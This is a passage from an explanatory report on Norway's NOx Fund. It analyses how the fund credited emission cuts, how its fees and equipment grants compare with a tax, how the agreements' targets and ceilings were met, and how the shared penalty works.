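The second agreement was meant to produce cuts beyond what the law required. If the pollution authorities ordered a factory to clean its exhaust, the resulting cut did not count towards the target. Neither did a cut from lower production, or one the state had already subsidised as a NOx measure. The Fund could count a new ship's low emissions only to the extent that they were below the emission standard in force, and a new plant's only to the extent that they were below what the best available techniques would achieve.

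Our shipowner's SCR system passes this test as long as no rule requires it. Ferries were harder to judge, because counties hire private companies to run them and can demand clean technology in the contract. The Fund turned down ferry companies when the county required a certain technology or emission level. Yet it also promised grants for 19 ferries, mostly electric, and set aside 160 million kroner for them. NOx-fondet argues that its grants made it possible for counties to demand emission-free ferries.

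If that is right, the grants caused cuts that someone checking only the ferry contract would have credited to the county. Conversely, a county that knew the Fund would help pay for batteries could leave them out of its formal conditions and still choose the company that offered them. The rule excluded cuts that a public authority had formally ordered, but it did not exclude every cut that would have happened anyway.

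### Counting cuts at a normal level of activity

The first two agreements set targets for cuts, not for total emissions. To count a cut, DNV needed a figure for each ship or plant before and after the work. The second agreement defined an existing source's *normal emissions* as its emission factor multiplied by its normal activity, which was usually its average energy use over the previous three years. The Fund could then count the difference:

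*Credited cut = normal activity × (emission factor before − emission factor after)*

Grieg and colleagues give the example of a ship that uses 100 megawatt-hours of energy a year and emits 5 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. The owner installs equipment that halves the emissions per kilowatt-hour and then uses the ship twice as much.

| | Before | After, same activity | After, twice the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
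| Energy used | 100 MWh | 100 MWh | 200 MWh |
| NOx per kilowatt-hour | 5 g | 2.5 g | 2.5 g |
| Actual emissions | 500 kg | 250 kg | 500 kg |
| Credited cut | None | 250 kg | 250 kg |

In the last column, the ship emits as much as before, but the associations get credit for the full 250 kilograms. The credit reflects a real effect, because the busier ship would have emitted 1,000 kilograms without the equipment, which therefore avoids 500. But the treaty limits Norway's total emissions, and the ship's contribution to that total has not fallen.

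The method makes sense because a shipowner decides what equipment to buy but has little control over how much freight there is to carry. If the associations had promised lower total emissions, a boom in shipping could have made them miss the target despite their investments, and a recession could have let them meet it without investing. Counting cuts at normal activity removed both effects, but it left the state with the risk that growth in traffic or oil production would cancel out the cuts.

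DNV lowered the credit if a ship sailed less than assumed in the application, and it could ask for a full year of data if the owner had permanently changed how the ship was used. The credit stayed the same after the verification period, so if the owner later moved the ship to foreign waters, the ship's emission cut remained in the Fund's total even though the equipment no longer lowered Norwegian emissions.

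From April 2009 to March 2013, the Fund added cuts of almost 19,000 tonnes a year to its accounts. Yet its participants reported 88,973 tonnes of NOx for 2013, only about 4,800 less than for 2008. Part of the gap arose because more firms joined, which added their emissions to the total. NOx-fondet also points to changes in activity and in how firms used their ships and machinery. The credited tonnes therefore cannot be used to measure how much emissions fell, although the gap does not prove that the equipment failed.

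### The associations met their targets, but Norway missed its limit

The parties lowered the first agreement's target to 18,000 tonnes, and the second agreement added 16,000. If the Fund exceeded the target in one period, it could carry the surplus over to the next.

| Period | Target (tonnes) | New verified cuts | Surplus from earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to March 2009 | 2,000 | 5,030 | None |
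| April 2009 to March 2010 | 4,000 | 5,072 | 3,030 |
| April 2010 to March 2011 | 5,000 | 4,286 | 4,102 |
| April to December 2011 | 7,000 | 5,493 | 3,388 |
| January to March 2012 | 3,000 | 1,764 | 1,881 |
| April 2012 to March 2013 | 2,000 | 2,368 | 645 |
| April 2013 to March 2015 | 4,000 | 6,467 | 1,013 |
| April 2015 to March 2017 | 4,000 | 3,468 | 3,480 |

The associations met the first target with cuts of 19,881 tonnes, and they met every other target in the table when surpluses from earlier periods were counted. In four of the eight periods, the new cuts alone fell more than 10% short, which would have triggered the tax without those surpluses. Counting them was fair, because an early cut keeps NOx out of the air for longer than a late one.

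The last target, for 2017, was 3,000 tonnes. The Fund entered the year with a surplus of 2,948 tonnes, so it needed only 52 more. It had projects for about 3,500 under way. Rasai's 2019 talk about the scheme, *Støtteordninger NOx fondet*, puts the total since 2008 at 36,000 tonnes, compared with the 34,000 promised for the two agreements. As of 2024, participants had never had to pay the penalty, according to Grieg and colleagues.

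Norway as a whole did much worse, emitting just over 202,000 tonnes of NOx in 2010, when the treaty allowed 156,000. When Norway adopted the EU's matching rules on national emission limits, the government stated in *Utslippstak for forurensende gasser innlemmet i EØS-avtalen* that the country would not comply in 2010. It pointed to the tax and the agreement as the policies that would bring emissions down.

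The associations had not broken their agreement, which covered only part of Norway's emissions and did not require 7,000 of its 18,000 tonnes of cuts until the end of 2011. Statistics Norway's *NOx still a challenge, NMVOC on target* (2009) gave an official estimate of 179,000 tonnes for 2008. That was 23,000 tonnes above Norway's limit, more than the whole of the first agreement could remove. Later estimates put the gap in 2010 at twice that size.

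The parties based the second agreement on a forecast that Norway would emit about 156,000 tonnes in both 2012 and 2015 if the associations kept their earlier promises. The forecast left no margin below Norway's limit, and emissions stayed above the limit until 2014. The ministry had the right to seek a stricter target from 2013, but the target stayed at 16,000 tonnes. The state did not make the participants responsible for their total emissions until the third agreement.

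## 2012 to 2020: the economics of returning fees as equipment subsidies

Shipowners paid the Fund 4 kroner per kilogram of NOx throughout the first two agreements. Avoiding such a low fee would not by itself justify spending 15 kroner to remove a kilogram, but owners still bought equipment because the Fund paid most of the price. *Mechanism design for refunding emissions payment* (Hagem, Holtsmark and Sterner, 2012) works out how the fee and the grant combine. It compares this method with an ordinary tax and with refunds based on output, using cost data from the Fund as an illustration. *Refunding Emission Payments* (Hagem, Hoel and Sterner, 2020) extends the theory.

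Both papers conclude that a fund can cut emissions as much as a tax with a much lower charge, but that firms will then buy too much equipment and do too little to reduce emissions in other ways.

### How a low fee can match a high tax

Suppose a firm would emit *E* kilograms of NOx a year if it did nothing, and that cutting *a* kilograms costs it *C(a)* kroner a year. The price of a machine counts as a yearly cost, spread over the machine's lifetime. The firm pays a fee of *e* kroner for each kilogram it still emits, and the fund covers a share *s* of the cost of the equipment. The firm's yearly bill is then:

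*Bill = (1 − s) × C(a) + e × (E − a)*

If the firm removes one more kilogram, it pays its own share of the marginal abatement cost and saves the fee. It keeps cutting until the two are equal:

*(1 − s) × marginal abatement cost = e*

*Marginal abatement cost = e / (1 − s)*

Under a plain tax, a firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals the tax rate. If a fund covers a share *s* of the equipment's price, the firm pays the rest, so a fee of *e* leads to the same purchases as a tax of *e / (1 − s)*. When the fund pays 75%, the firm pays a quarter of the price and will buy equipment with an abatement cost of up to four times the fee.

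| Fee per kg | Grant share | Tax with the same effect on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kroner | 60% (SCR on ships, 2012–2013) | 10 kroner |
| 4 kroner | 75% | 16 kroner |
| 4 kroner | 80% | 20 kroner |
| 11 kroner | 75% | 44 kroner |
| 11 kroner | 80% | 55 kroner |

The actual tax was 15.39 kroner in 2008 and 21.59 kroner in 2017. At the highest grant shares, a shipowner therefore had about as much reason to buy equipment as under the tax, while an oil company had far more. With a 60% grant for SCR, the shipowner had less reason than under the tax. These differences fit Grieg and colleagues' conclusion, in their evaluation for Menon, that it is uncertain whether the first two agreements cut emissions more or less than the tax alone would have.

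Hagem and colleagues express the same condition differently. In their model, a firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals the fee it avoids plus the grant it receives for the extra kilogram. With a fee of 4 kroner and a 75% grant, the firm stops at the kilogram that costs 16 kroner to remove, for which it receives a grant of 12 kroner and avoids a fee of 4.

### Paying for the grants out of the fees

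Many combinations of fee and grant have the same effect as a tax of 20 kroner. A fund could charge 5 kroner and pay 75% of the cost of equipment, or charge 2 kroner and pay 90%. But only one combination will work if the fees have to cover the grants exactly.

Suppose a group of firms emits 100 tonnes of NOx a year, and cutting *a* tonnes costs them *a²/2* thousand kroner. The marginal abatement cost is *a* kroner per kilogram, so the twentieth tonne costs about 20 kroner per kilogram to remove. The state wants to cut emissions by 20 tonnes.

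A tax of 20 kroner per kilogram cuts the firms' emissions to 80 tonnes. The firms spend 200,000 kroner on equipment and pay 1.6 million kroner in tax on their remaining emissions.

A fund has to meet two conditions. The fee and the grant must together have the same effect as the tax, and the fees on 80 tonnes must pay for the grants. In thousands of kroner:

*e = 20 × (1 − s)*

*80 × e = 200 × s*

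Substituting the first equation into the second gives *1,600 × (1 − s) = 200 × s*. The grant share is therefore 1,600/1,800, or about 89%, and the fee is about 2.2 kroner per kilogram. The firms pay 178,000 kroner in fees, get all of it back in grants, and pay the remaining 22,000 kroner of the equipment cost themselves. Their total cost is 200,000 kroner, the same as the cost of the abatement, compared with 1.8 million under the tax.

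The same calculation works for any target. The grant share equals the revenue the tax would have raised, divided by that revenue plus the cost of abatement. A stricter target changes both amounts:

| Cut | Tax needed | Fee needed | Grant share | Cost of abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | 20 kroner per kg | 2.2 kroner per kg | 89% | 200,000 kroner |
| 40 tonnes | 40 kroner per kg | 10 kroner per kg | 75% | 800,000 kroner |
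| 60 tonnes | 60 kroner per kg | 25.7 kroner per kg | 57% | 1,800,000 kroner |

The tax has to triple between the first row and the last, but the fee has to rise almost twelvefold because the fund must pay for more equipment while charging for fewer emissions. The fee can therefore be very low only while the required cut is small, or costs little, relative to the firms' remaining emissions.

### Where the real Fund differs from the model

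In the model, the fund pays the same share of every measure's cost. The real Fund also capped its grants per kilogram of NOx removed per year. Ignoring interest, an SCR system that lasts ten years saves a shipowner 40 kroner in fees for each kilogram it removes per year. With an 80% grant and no cap, the owner would accept a price of up to 200 kroner for that reduction, or 20 kroner per kilogram removed. But from November 2015 the Fund paid at most 125 kroner for SCR on ships, so the owner would accept at most 165 kroner. The fee and the grant together then worked like a tax of 16.50 kroner per kilogram.

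The limit mattered more for firms with the high fee. An oil company would save 110 kroner over ten years. With a limit of 250 kroner, as for the rig Maersk Invincible, the company would accept a price of up to 360 kroner. That corresponds to a tax of 36 kroner per kilogram, well below the 55 in the simple formula.

These limits also protected the Fund. Hagem and colleagues (2020) warn that firms know their costs better than a fund does and can gain by overstating them. If a grant covers 80% of a machine's price and the supplier adds 100,000 kroner, the buyer pays only 20,000 of the increase and has little reason to bargain. Once the grant reaches the limit per kilogram, the buyer pays all of any further increase. Firms may also choose projects whose costs are hard to check. If a shipowner rebuilds an engine partly to save fuel, someone has to decide how much of the bill is for cutting NOx.

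Once an SCR system is installed, the grant that helped buy it no longer affects the owner's choice of whether to run it. Suppose urea costs 6 kroner per kilogram of NOx removed. With a tax of 15 kroner per kilogram, the owner saves money by running the system. With a fee of 4 kroner, the owner saves money by switching it off, even if the Fund paid 80% of the purchase price. Before the Fund introduced urea grants, it had to rely on verification and on firms' contractual duty to keep their equipment working. A 90% grant for urea would lower the owner's cost to 0.60 kroner, making it cheaper to run the system than to pay the fee. To match the tax completely, a fund would have to subsidize maintenance and all other running costs in the same way.

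The model also leaves out time. Hagem and colleagues do not consider irreversible investments or how refunds affect the invention of new equipment. A shipowner who expects larger grants next year has a reason to wait. NOx-fondet received fewer applications than usual in the first half of 2015, which it attributed to the fall in oil prices. That November, the fund raised the SCR limit from 100 to 125 kroner, so owners who had waited did better than those who had applied early. The increase made abatement more attractive without raising anyone's fee, but a fund can do this only while it has spare money.

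### Too little reason to produce less

The *e / (1 − s)* formula applies only to spending that the fund supports. A shipowner who cancels a voyage gets no grant and saves only the fee. With a fee of 4 kroner per kilogram of NOx and a 75% grant, the owner will spend up to 16 kroner per kilogram on equipment, but won't cancel a voyage that earns 5 kroner per kilogram before the fee. Cancelling it would cut emissions for less than a third of the cost of the most expensive equipment the owner would buy.

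*Refunding Emissions Payments* (Hagem, Hoel and colleagues, 2015), an intermediate version of the theory, adds better management to the neglected options. A company may burn less fuel by planning its routes better or sailing more slowly, but these changes involve no equipment for which it could claim a grant.

To see what this can cost, suppose the firms in the earlier example must cut 40 of their 100 tonnes and can now do so by producing less as well as by installing equipment. Cutting *r* tonnes by producing less costs them *0.3r²* thousand kroner in lost profit. The equipment costs the same as before.

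| | Tax | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per kg | 15 kroner | 6 kroner |
| Grant share | None | 80% |
| Cut with equipment | 15 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Cut by producing less | 25 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Cost of equipment and lost profit | 300,000 kroner | 480,000 kroner |
| Tax paid to the state | 900,000 kroner | 0 |
| Total cost to the firms | 1,200,000 kroner | 480,000 kroner |

The fund's fees again cover its grants exactly, at 360,000 kroner. The same cut in emissions costs 180,000 kroner more than under the tax, because the firms use twice as much equipment. They still prefer the fund, which saves them 720,000 kroner. Industry support for a fund is therefore weak evidence that the fund is the cheapest way to cut emissions.

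The example assumes that firms lose little profit when they produce less. If each cancelled voyage lost them a lot of profit, they would cancel few even under a tax, and the fund would waste less. Hagem and colleagues' general result shows the direction of the error, but its size depends on the industry.

Politicians may also want to keep production up. A tax alone would force some firms to close, and a refund can keep them open. Hagem and colleagues mention the jobs this saves, and the risk that production and its pollution would otherwise move abroad. Such a move would help Norway meet its NOx limit, but the emissions would still damage forests and lakes in other countries, or in Norway if the wind carried them back.

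### Unequal fees and free emissions

The difference between the two fees caused a further loss. With a 75% grant and no limit per kilogram, a shipowner paying a fee of 4 kroner per kilogram would turn down a measure costing 17 kroner per kilogram, while an oil company paying 11 would accept one costing 43. Norway would get the same reduction for 26 kroner less per kilogram if the ship made the cut instead of the platform. The limits on grants narrowed this cost gap but did not close it.

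NOx-fondet's *Miljøavtalen om NOx 2018-2025* (2017), the Norwegian version of the later participant contract, lets the board charge some types of firm more if it first consults the association that represents them and reaches an agreement with it. The Fund also promised to reduce the difference between the fees from the earlier periods. The cheapest way to cut a given amount of NOx is to give all firms the same incentive, but a fee that a trade association will accept may depend on what its members can afford.

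As with any full refund, the firms also pay the public nothing for the damage they still do, which conflicts with the polluter-pays principle. In the example with a 20-tonne cut, the state gives up 1.6 million kroner that could replace other taxes.

### A fund that would pay for every kind of cut

Arild Heimvik's *Refunded emission payments scheme* (2020) shows how a fund could give firms the right incentive to produce less. In its model, firms build up equipment that gradually wears out, while the state sets a declining path for emissions. The fund pays a firm for each kilogram of emissions it cuts, whether by installing equipment or by producing less.

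Each kilogram cut then saves the firm the fee and earns it the refund. If the two add up to the best tax rate, firms choose the same mix of equipment and lower production as they would under the tax. For the fund to balance its budget, the fee must be:

*Fee = tax rate × share of original emissions cut*

In the first example, the firms cut 20 of their 100 tonnes, so the fee is 20% of 20 kroner, or 4 kroner per kilogram. The refund is the other 16 kroner for each kilogram cut. The fund collects 320,000 kroner on the remaining 80 tonnes and pays it out for the 20 tonnes cut. The firms as a group again bear only the 200,000 kroner cost of abatement.

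Heimvik based this design on the Norwegian Fund. Under its guide, the Fund set grants according to the yearly cut in NOx but supported only technical installations, whereas Heimvik's result depends on paying for lower production too.

The result also depends on generous payments. In the example, the firms would receive 320,000 kroner for equipment that cost 200,000, or 160% of its price. The guide Heimvik cites limited support to 70%. Heimvik multiplies this limit by a support rate that can adjust freely, so the limit never restricts what the fund can pay. With a real 70% limit, the fund could not pay the refunds that the result requires.

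It is also hard to find out how much each firm would have emitted anyway. Heimvik assumes that this amount is known and constant. In practice, a company about to sell a ship could claim payment for all of the ship's emissions. If a fund instead calculated each cut from how much the firm used its ships, as the Norwegian Fund did, a busier firm could earn a larger payment, which would give it a reason to produce more. Hagem and colleagues warn about this kind of hidden production subsidy in their 2020 paper, and model grants as a share of the equipment's cost instead.

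In *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme*, Amundsen and Heimvik (2024) again compare two ways of refunding the money. They again find that both can reach the state's targets and that one can reproduce the results of the best tax.

### How refunds by output compare

Sweden has refunded its NOx charge to plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce since 1992. The charge first applied to boilers and turbines that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year, and Sweden lowered the threshold to 25 in 1997. The rate was 40 Swedish kronor per kilogram at first and 50 from 2008.

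Heimvik reports that these plants emitted an average of 0.41 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour in 1992. An average plant therefore paid about 16.40 kronor per megawatt-hour and got the same amount back. After the refund, a plant that emitted 0.3 kilograms paid 12 kronor and gained 4.40, while a plant that emitted 0.6 kilograms paid 24 and lost 7.60. Plants had a strong reason to install equipment, because each could save 40 kronor by removing another kilogram of NOx, with almost no effect on its refund.

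Refunding the fee per megawatt-hour gives an average plant almost no reason to produce less, because the refund on its last megawatt-hour cancels out the fee. A cleaner plant can even profit by expanding. Firms therefore have to make more of the total emissions cut with equipment, and Hagem and colleagues show that the fee must be higher than a plain tax to reach the same target. Industry may still accept a high fee more easily, because the average plant gets all its money back.

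Hagem and colleagues find that neither kind of refund is always better. Equipment grants lead to lower production and lower total costs than output-based refunds if emissions rise roughly in proportion to output. Output-based refunds can do better if each extra unit of production causes much more pollution than the last.

Firms may disagree about which method is best. Clean firms tend to favour refunds based on output, and some earn more under them than they would with no charge at all. Grants for equipment leave every firm worse off than no policy would, because each firm pays fees and part of the price of its equipment. Dirty firms still tend to prefer grants, especially if they were about to replace old machinery. Heimvik's simulation of invented firms gives a similar ranking. Firms with high emissions per unit of output do best when refunds depend on emission cuts and worst when they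 depend on output. The sizes of the simulated gains are less informative, because the output scheme pays a typical firm more than the firm pays in.

Between 1992 and 2013, the Swedish plants' emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 56%, but their total emissions fell by only 14%, from 15,305 to 13,165 tonnes, so their energy production must have roughly doubled. Part of that increase must have come from the smaller plants that joined in 1997, so the refund's effect on production is unclear from these figures. Heimvik considers the method effective at lowering emissions per unit of energy, although the figures include no comparison with similar plants that did not pay the charge.

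Grants were easier to apply in Norway because it had no common measure of output like Sweden's. But a fund does not have to pay such a high share of the cost. Hagem and colleagues report that France used revenue from charges on several air pollutants to fund grants covering 15% of the cost of ordinary abatement projects and 30% of the cost of innovative ones. By the formula above, a fee combined with a 15% grant has the same effect as a tax 1.18 times as high, and a fee combined with a 30% grant has the same effect as a tax 1.43 times as high. Most of the incentive in France therefore had to come from the charge itself.

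### The Green Tax Commission's criticism

In August 2014 the Norwegian government appointed a Green Tax Commission of seven experts to study how it could tax environmental damage more and other things less. Michael Hoel, who co-wrote the 2015 and 2020 papers, was a member. The commission delivered its unanimous report, Finansdepartementet's *Sett pris på miljøet* (2015), in December 2015.

According to the commission, a tax is the cheapest way to reduce environmental damage if its rate equals the damage from one more unit of pollution, or is high enough for Norway to meet its international obligations. The commission wanted the state to use the revenue to lower general taxes on people and companies, and argued that the state would lose this benefit if it introduced new earmarked subsidies. This argument was about environmental taxes in general, but it applies equally to a fund that keeps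 its fees for its own members.

The commission's recommendations also cover the NOx and sulphur agreements, and the Norwegian Government's *Environmental Pricing* (2015) gives them in English. The commission considered a tax better in principle than voluntary agreements, and wanted the state to evaluate both agreements before signing new ones. It also wanted the state to consider higher taxes on the NOx and sulphur dioxide emissions that do the most harm, such as those from ships in port. Norway's uniform NOx tax does not account for this difference in harm, and neither does a fund that pays the same for a kilogram cut far out at sea as for one cut in a harbour.

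The state signed a third NOx agreement in 2017. In a 2024 evaluation, Grieg and colleagues judged a pure tax the most cost-effective option, as the commission had.

### Possible reasons to prefer grants

Hagem and colleagues' main reply to this kind of criticism is that political opposition from industry may prevent a government from setting a tax as high as it should be. The relevant comparison may then be between a low tax that achieves little and a fund that achieves more, even if the fund wastes some money.

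This fits Norway only partly. Parliament put a tax of 15 kroner per kilogram into force before the Fund existed, so that rate was politically possible, though a much higher one might not have been. In 2006 the government expected the most expensive cuts it needed to cost up to 50 or 60 kroner per kilogram. With a fee of 11 kroner, an 80% grant could make measures costing up to 55 kroner worthwhile, provided the limit per kilogram did not reduce the grant. Parliament later raised the tax to 21.59 kroner, but by then few firms paid it, so the increase is poor evidence that industry would have accepted a higher tax.

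Grants could also help firms that cannot borrow enough. Under a tax, a small fishing company might want an SCR system that would pay for itself but be unable to get a loan for it. ESA accepted a similar argument in 2008. But the Fund paid only after the owner had bought and installed the equipment, so the company still needed a loan for the full price, although a promised grant might reassure its bank. The argument is also weak for large oil companies, which paid the higher fee and therefore had the strongest incentive to apply for grants.

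Another possible obstacle is that the owner of one ship may not think it worthwhile to study every available technique, even if one of them would save money. The NOx Fund made firms look for cheap measures by requiring each participant to update its plan every two years, and it published the names of suppliers whose equipment it had supported. These arrangements can benefit many firms at little cost, but a state could combine them with a tax without paying 80% of the equipment's price.

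Cautious firms may also delay investments that would be profitable on average. Under a tax, the owner in the earlier SCR example would spend 5.5 million kroner on the system and recover the money over several years, if the ship stayed in Norway and Parliament kept the tax high. The Fund repaid 4 million soon after the owner showed that the system worked, so only 1.5 million remained at risk for longer. The owner still bore some risk at the start, because the grant was smaller if the system removed less NOx.

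The Green Tax Commission accepted some of these arguments for new technology. It noted that firms cannot be sure of future environmental policy, and that early users of a technology help later ones by giving suppliers experience. A technology can also become more useful as more people adopt it. For example, a port has more reason to build a filling station for sixty gas-powered ships than for three. The commission supported temporary grants in such cases, usually alongside a tax. These arguments support the Fund's early grants for gas and battery ships better than its grants for ordinary engine rebuilding, which shipyards already knew how to do.

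The state could have offered such grants itself while collecting the full tax, but the state-aid rules would have kept them much smaller than the Fund's.

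## 2018 to 2027: a ceiling on total emissions and a shared penalty

Under the first two agreements, the associations promised to cut NOx emissions by a set number of tonnes. DNV calculated the cuts at each ship's or plant's normal level of activity. The third agreement, signed on 24 May 2017, instead puts a ceiling on the covered sources' total NOx emissions. The Norwegian Environment Agency checks the total against the ceiling every two years, and if it is too high, the participants owe tax.

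This moved the risk of growing activity from the state to the firms. If a shipowner halves a ship's emissions per kilowatt-hour but then uses the ship twice as much, it emits as much as before, and the associations no longer get credit for a cut. NOx-fondet (2018) told participants at an information meeting in April 2018 that if activity grew beyond its 2017 level, they would have to make up for it with further cuts, at the same firm or elsewhere. Conversely, a recession or a factory closure now helps the participants comply even if nobody buys any equipment.

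In *NOx tax exemption for 2018–2025* (2018), the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) counted the new type of target among the agreement's "non-material modifications". Still, the new target was a large change for the firms, because meeting it now depended on swings in freight and oil production that they could only partly control.

### The ceilings and their revision

The parties based the original ceilings on an estimate that the covered sources had emitted 97,000 tonnes in 2016. By the end of 2017 the estimate had risen to 102,255 tonnes, and the environment ministry raised every ceiling accordingly in a letter dated 18 December 2017, four days before Norway asked ESA to approve the tax exemption. The revised figures and the 2026–2027 ceiling come from Klima- og miljødepartementet's *Tillegg for perioden 2026-2027 til Miljøavtale om reduksjon av NOX-utslipp* (2022), the supplement that extended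 the agreement.

| Period | Original ceiling (tonnes) | Revised ceiling (tonnes) | Revised average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 192,000 | 202,510 | 101,255 |
| 2020–2021 | 182,000 | 192,510 | 96,255 |
| 2022–2023 | 172,000 | 182,510 | 91,255 |
| 2024–2025 | 162,000 | 172,510 | 86,255 |
| 2026–2027 | None | 161,000 | 80,500 |

The revision added 5,255 tonnes a year to each ceiling, exactly the increase in the estimate for 2016. The firms still had to get 16,000 tonnes below the 2016 level by 2024–2025. The higher ceilings did not necessarily make this easier, because if the new estimate included emissions that the old one had missed, later totals would include them too.

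However, the first ceiling required very little. NOx-fondet put taxable emissions at 85,000 tonnes in 2017 and untaxed emissions from industrial processes at 14,000 tonnes in 2016. The total of 99,000 tonnes was already about 2,000 below the yearly average allowed for 2018–2019. The original ceiling would have required the firms to cut about 3,000 tonnes.

The state and the 15 associations signed the two-year extension on 5 May 2022. The last ceiling is 11,510 tonnes below the one before it, while the earlier ceilings were 10,000 tonnes apart. From 2020, either side could also demand new talks on the agreement, a right only the state had under the second agreement.

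### How the penalty works

The penalty is a share of the ordinary NOx tax. The NOx Fund's participant contract gives the formula:

*Penalty per kilogram = 15 × percentage overshoot × tax rate*

Until the end of 2025, participants owed nothing if they exceeded the ceiling by 3% or less. Above 3%, the formula applied to the whole overshoot, not just the part above the threshold, so the penalty jumped from nothing to 45% of the tax. The original agreement removed this tolerance for its last period, 2024–2025. The extension made 2026–2027 the last period instead, so participants gained a tolerance of about 5,175 tonnes for 2024–2025.

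In 2026–2027 any overshoot triggers the penalty. The table assumes that Parliament leaves the tax at its 2026 rate of 26.94 kroner per kilogram.

| Overshoot in 2026–2027 | Excess tonnes over two years | Share of the tax owed | Penalty per kg | Owed under the earlier 3% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,610 | 15% | 4.04 kroner | No |
| 3% | 4,830 | 45% | 12.12 kroner | No |
| 4% | 6,440 | 60% | 16.16 kroner | Yes |
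| 5% | 8,050 | 75% | 20.21 kroner | Yes |
| 6.67% or more | 10,733 or more | 100% | 26.94 kroner | Yes |

If emissions exceed the ceiling by 4%, a shipowner who emits 50 tonnes a year owes 16.16 kroner for every kilogram emitted over the two years, or about 1.6 million kroner. The owner must pay by 18 July of the following year and does not get back any fees already paid to the Fund. Under the first agreement, a firm's fee and penalty together could not exceed the ordinary tax. Now that limit applies only to the penalty. With the same 4% overshoot, an oil company that had paid a fee of 17 kroner per kilogram would pay 33.16 kroner per kilogram in total, more than a firm that had never joined. The state may also terminate the agreement if emissions exceed the ceiling by 5%.

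The new formula penalizes small shortfalls less than the first agreement did, and large ones much more. The firms had promised to cut 16,000 tonnes a year by 2024–2025. The 3% tolerance let them miss about 16% of that cut without penalty, compared with 10% under the old rules. But if they had missed a quarter of the cut, they would have owed 70% of the tax, instead of 25% under the old formula.

Emissions from industrial processes count towards the ceiling, but the tax does not cover them, so the firms responsible pay neither the fee nor the penalty on them. Some of these firms had not joined NOx-fondet by April 2018. The fund wanted them to join so that it could track their emissions, and because it thought their membership might discourage the authorities from extending the tax to those emissions.

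### Higher fees and larger grants

For 2018 the Fund's board raised the lower fee from 4 to 6 kroner per kilogram and the offshore fee from 11 to 12. The Fund told participants to expect a lower fee of 6 to 10 kroner and an offshore fee of 12 to 15 kroner in later years. By 2023 the fees were 11 and 17 kroner, above both ranges. The lower fee, paid by shipowners and land-based industry, rose by a larger percentage, in line with the Fund's promise to bring the two rates closer together.

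The tax exemption was worth 1.71 billion kroner in 2025, according to Norway's Ministry of Finance, while the Fund collects about 1 billion a year. Participants therefore pay the Fund, on average, a little under 60% of what they would owe in tax, or roughly 15 kroner per kilogram. That is close to the average expected from fees of 11 and 17 kroner, since the oil industry accounts for about half of the taxable emissions.

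The Fund also paid more for each cut. In 2018 it paid up to 250 kroner per kilogram for SCR on ships, twice the earlier limit, and up to 500 kroner for batteries, gas engines and electrification, but still no more than 80% of the cost. If an SCR system lasts ten years, the earlier fee and grant gave a shipowner the same incentive to buy it as a tax of 16.50 kroner per kilogram. With a fee of 6 kroner, the owner would save 60 kroner over ten years. That would cover the owner's 20% share of a price of up to 300 kroner, with the Fund paying the other 240 kroner, so the incentive matched a tax of 30 kroner. The actual tax was 21.94 kroner, so a shipowner now had more reason to buy SCR than a firm that paid the tax.

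NOx-fondet added special offers where ordinary grants had not been enough. Owners of offshore supply ships could get a fixed 5 million kroner for fitting batteries, and 4 kroner per kilowatt-hour charged from shore. Drilling rigs could get at least 5 million kroner for a measure that cut their emissions by more than 10%, without the usual requirement of two years' work in Norway.

### Compliance with the ceilings

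After each two-year period, the Environment Agency gives the parties a preliminary assessment by 1 May and makes its decision by 15 June. When Menon published its evaluation in April 2024, participants had never paid the penalty, so they had stayed within the 3% tolerance in both 2018–2019 and 2020–2021.

The decision on 2022–2023 was due in June 2024. The Ministry of Finance reported no penalty in its consultation paper of April 2026 and expected only about 46 million kroner in NOx tax that year.

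The agency's latest deadline, for 2024–2025, was 15 June 2026. Emissions data suggest that the ceiling was met. Norway emitted 84,594 tonnes in 2024, excluding road traffic, farming, tractors and construction machinery, which the agreement does not cover. That is below the ceiling's yearly average of 86,255 tonnes, even though it includes boats and boilers too small for the tax. The value of the tax exemption in 2025 corresponds to about 65,000 tonnes of taxable emissions. If industrial processes still emitted 14,000 tonnes, the 2025 total was about 79,000 tonnes.

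A total of 79,000 tonnes would also be below the 2026–2027 ceiling, but by only 1,500 tonnes a year. A busy year for shipping could use up that margin, and the firms no longer have the 3% tolerance. The agency will decide on this period by June 2028. The agreement will have expired by then, unless the parties extend it to 2030 as Offshore Norge (2026) has proposed.

### Discipline and free riding

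A shared penalty gives the participants as a group a very strong reason to stay below the ceiling, but it gives most single firms a weak one. Suppose the participants are heading for a 4% overshoot in 2026–2027, and our shipowner removes one more kilogram of NOx. The owner avoids the penalty of 16.16 kroner on that kilogram. The slightly smaller overshoot also lowers the penalty rate for everyone. With about 139,000 tonnes of taxable emissions over the two years, this saves the participants another 350 kroner in total, of which the shipowner's share is 0.25 kroner.

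| One more kilogram cut, at a 4% overshoot | Saved by the firm that makes the cut | Saved by all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the kilogram itself | 16.16 kroner | 16.16 kroner |
| Lower penalty rate, firm with 50 tonnes a year | 0.25 kroner | 350 kroner |
| Lower penalty rate, firm with a tenth of taxable emissions | 35 kroner | 350 kroner |

A large oil company therefore has more reason than a small shipping company to care about the total. If firms expect to meet the ceiling, they can ignore even the 16.16 kroner, and emitting less saves them only the fee. The fund had 840 participants at the end of 2019, according to NOx-fondet's *Årsrapport 2019*, so most could reasonably assume that their own emissions would not decide whether the ceiling was met.

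The contract does little to stop a firm from leaving emission cuts to others. It sets no limit on a single firm's emissions, so an owner who doubles a ship's traffic pays more fees but does not breach the contract. Each firm has to look for cost-effective measures, but NOx-fondet's *NOx-veiledning* (2020), the Fund's guide to applying for grants, does not require firms to share their plans unless the Fund checks them. The Fund also accepts that a firm may have no worthwhile measures at a given time. It can expel a firm for a serious breach, such as failing to pay or report, if the firm does not fix the breach within 30 days of a written warning.

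The penalty works better as pressure on the Fund's board. The board answers to the associations whose members would all have to pay, and it can raise fees and grants to give each firm an incentive to help meet the collective target. The contract lets it raise the fee up to the full tax rate if that is needed to keep emissions under the ceiling. The increases since 2018 fit this explanation, although the Fund also needed more money because firms had already made many of the cheapest cuts.

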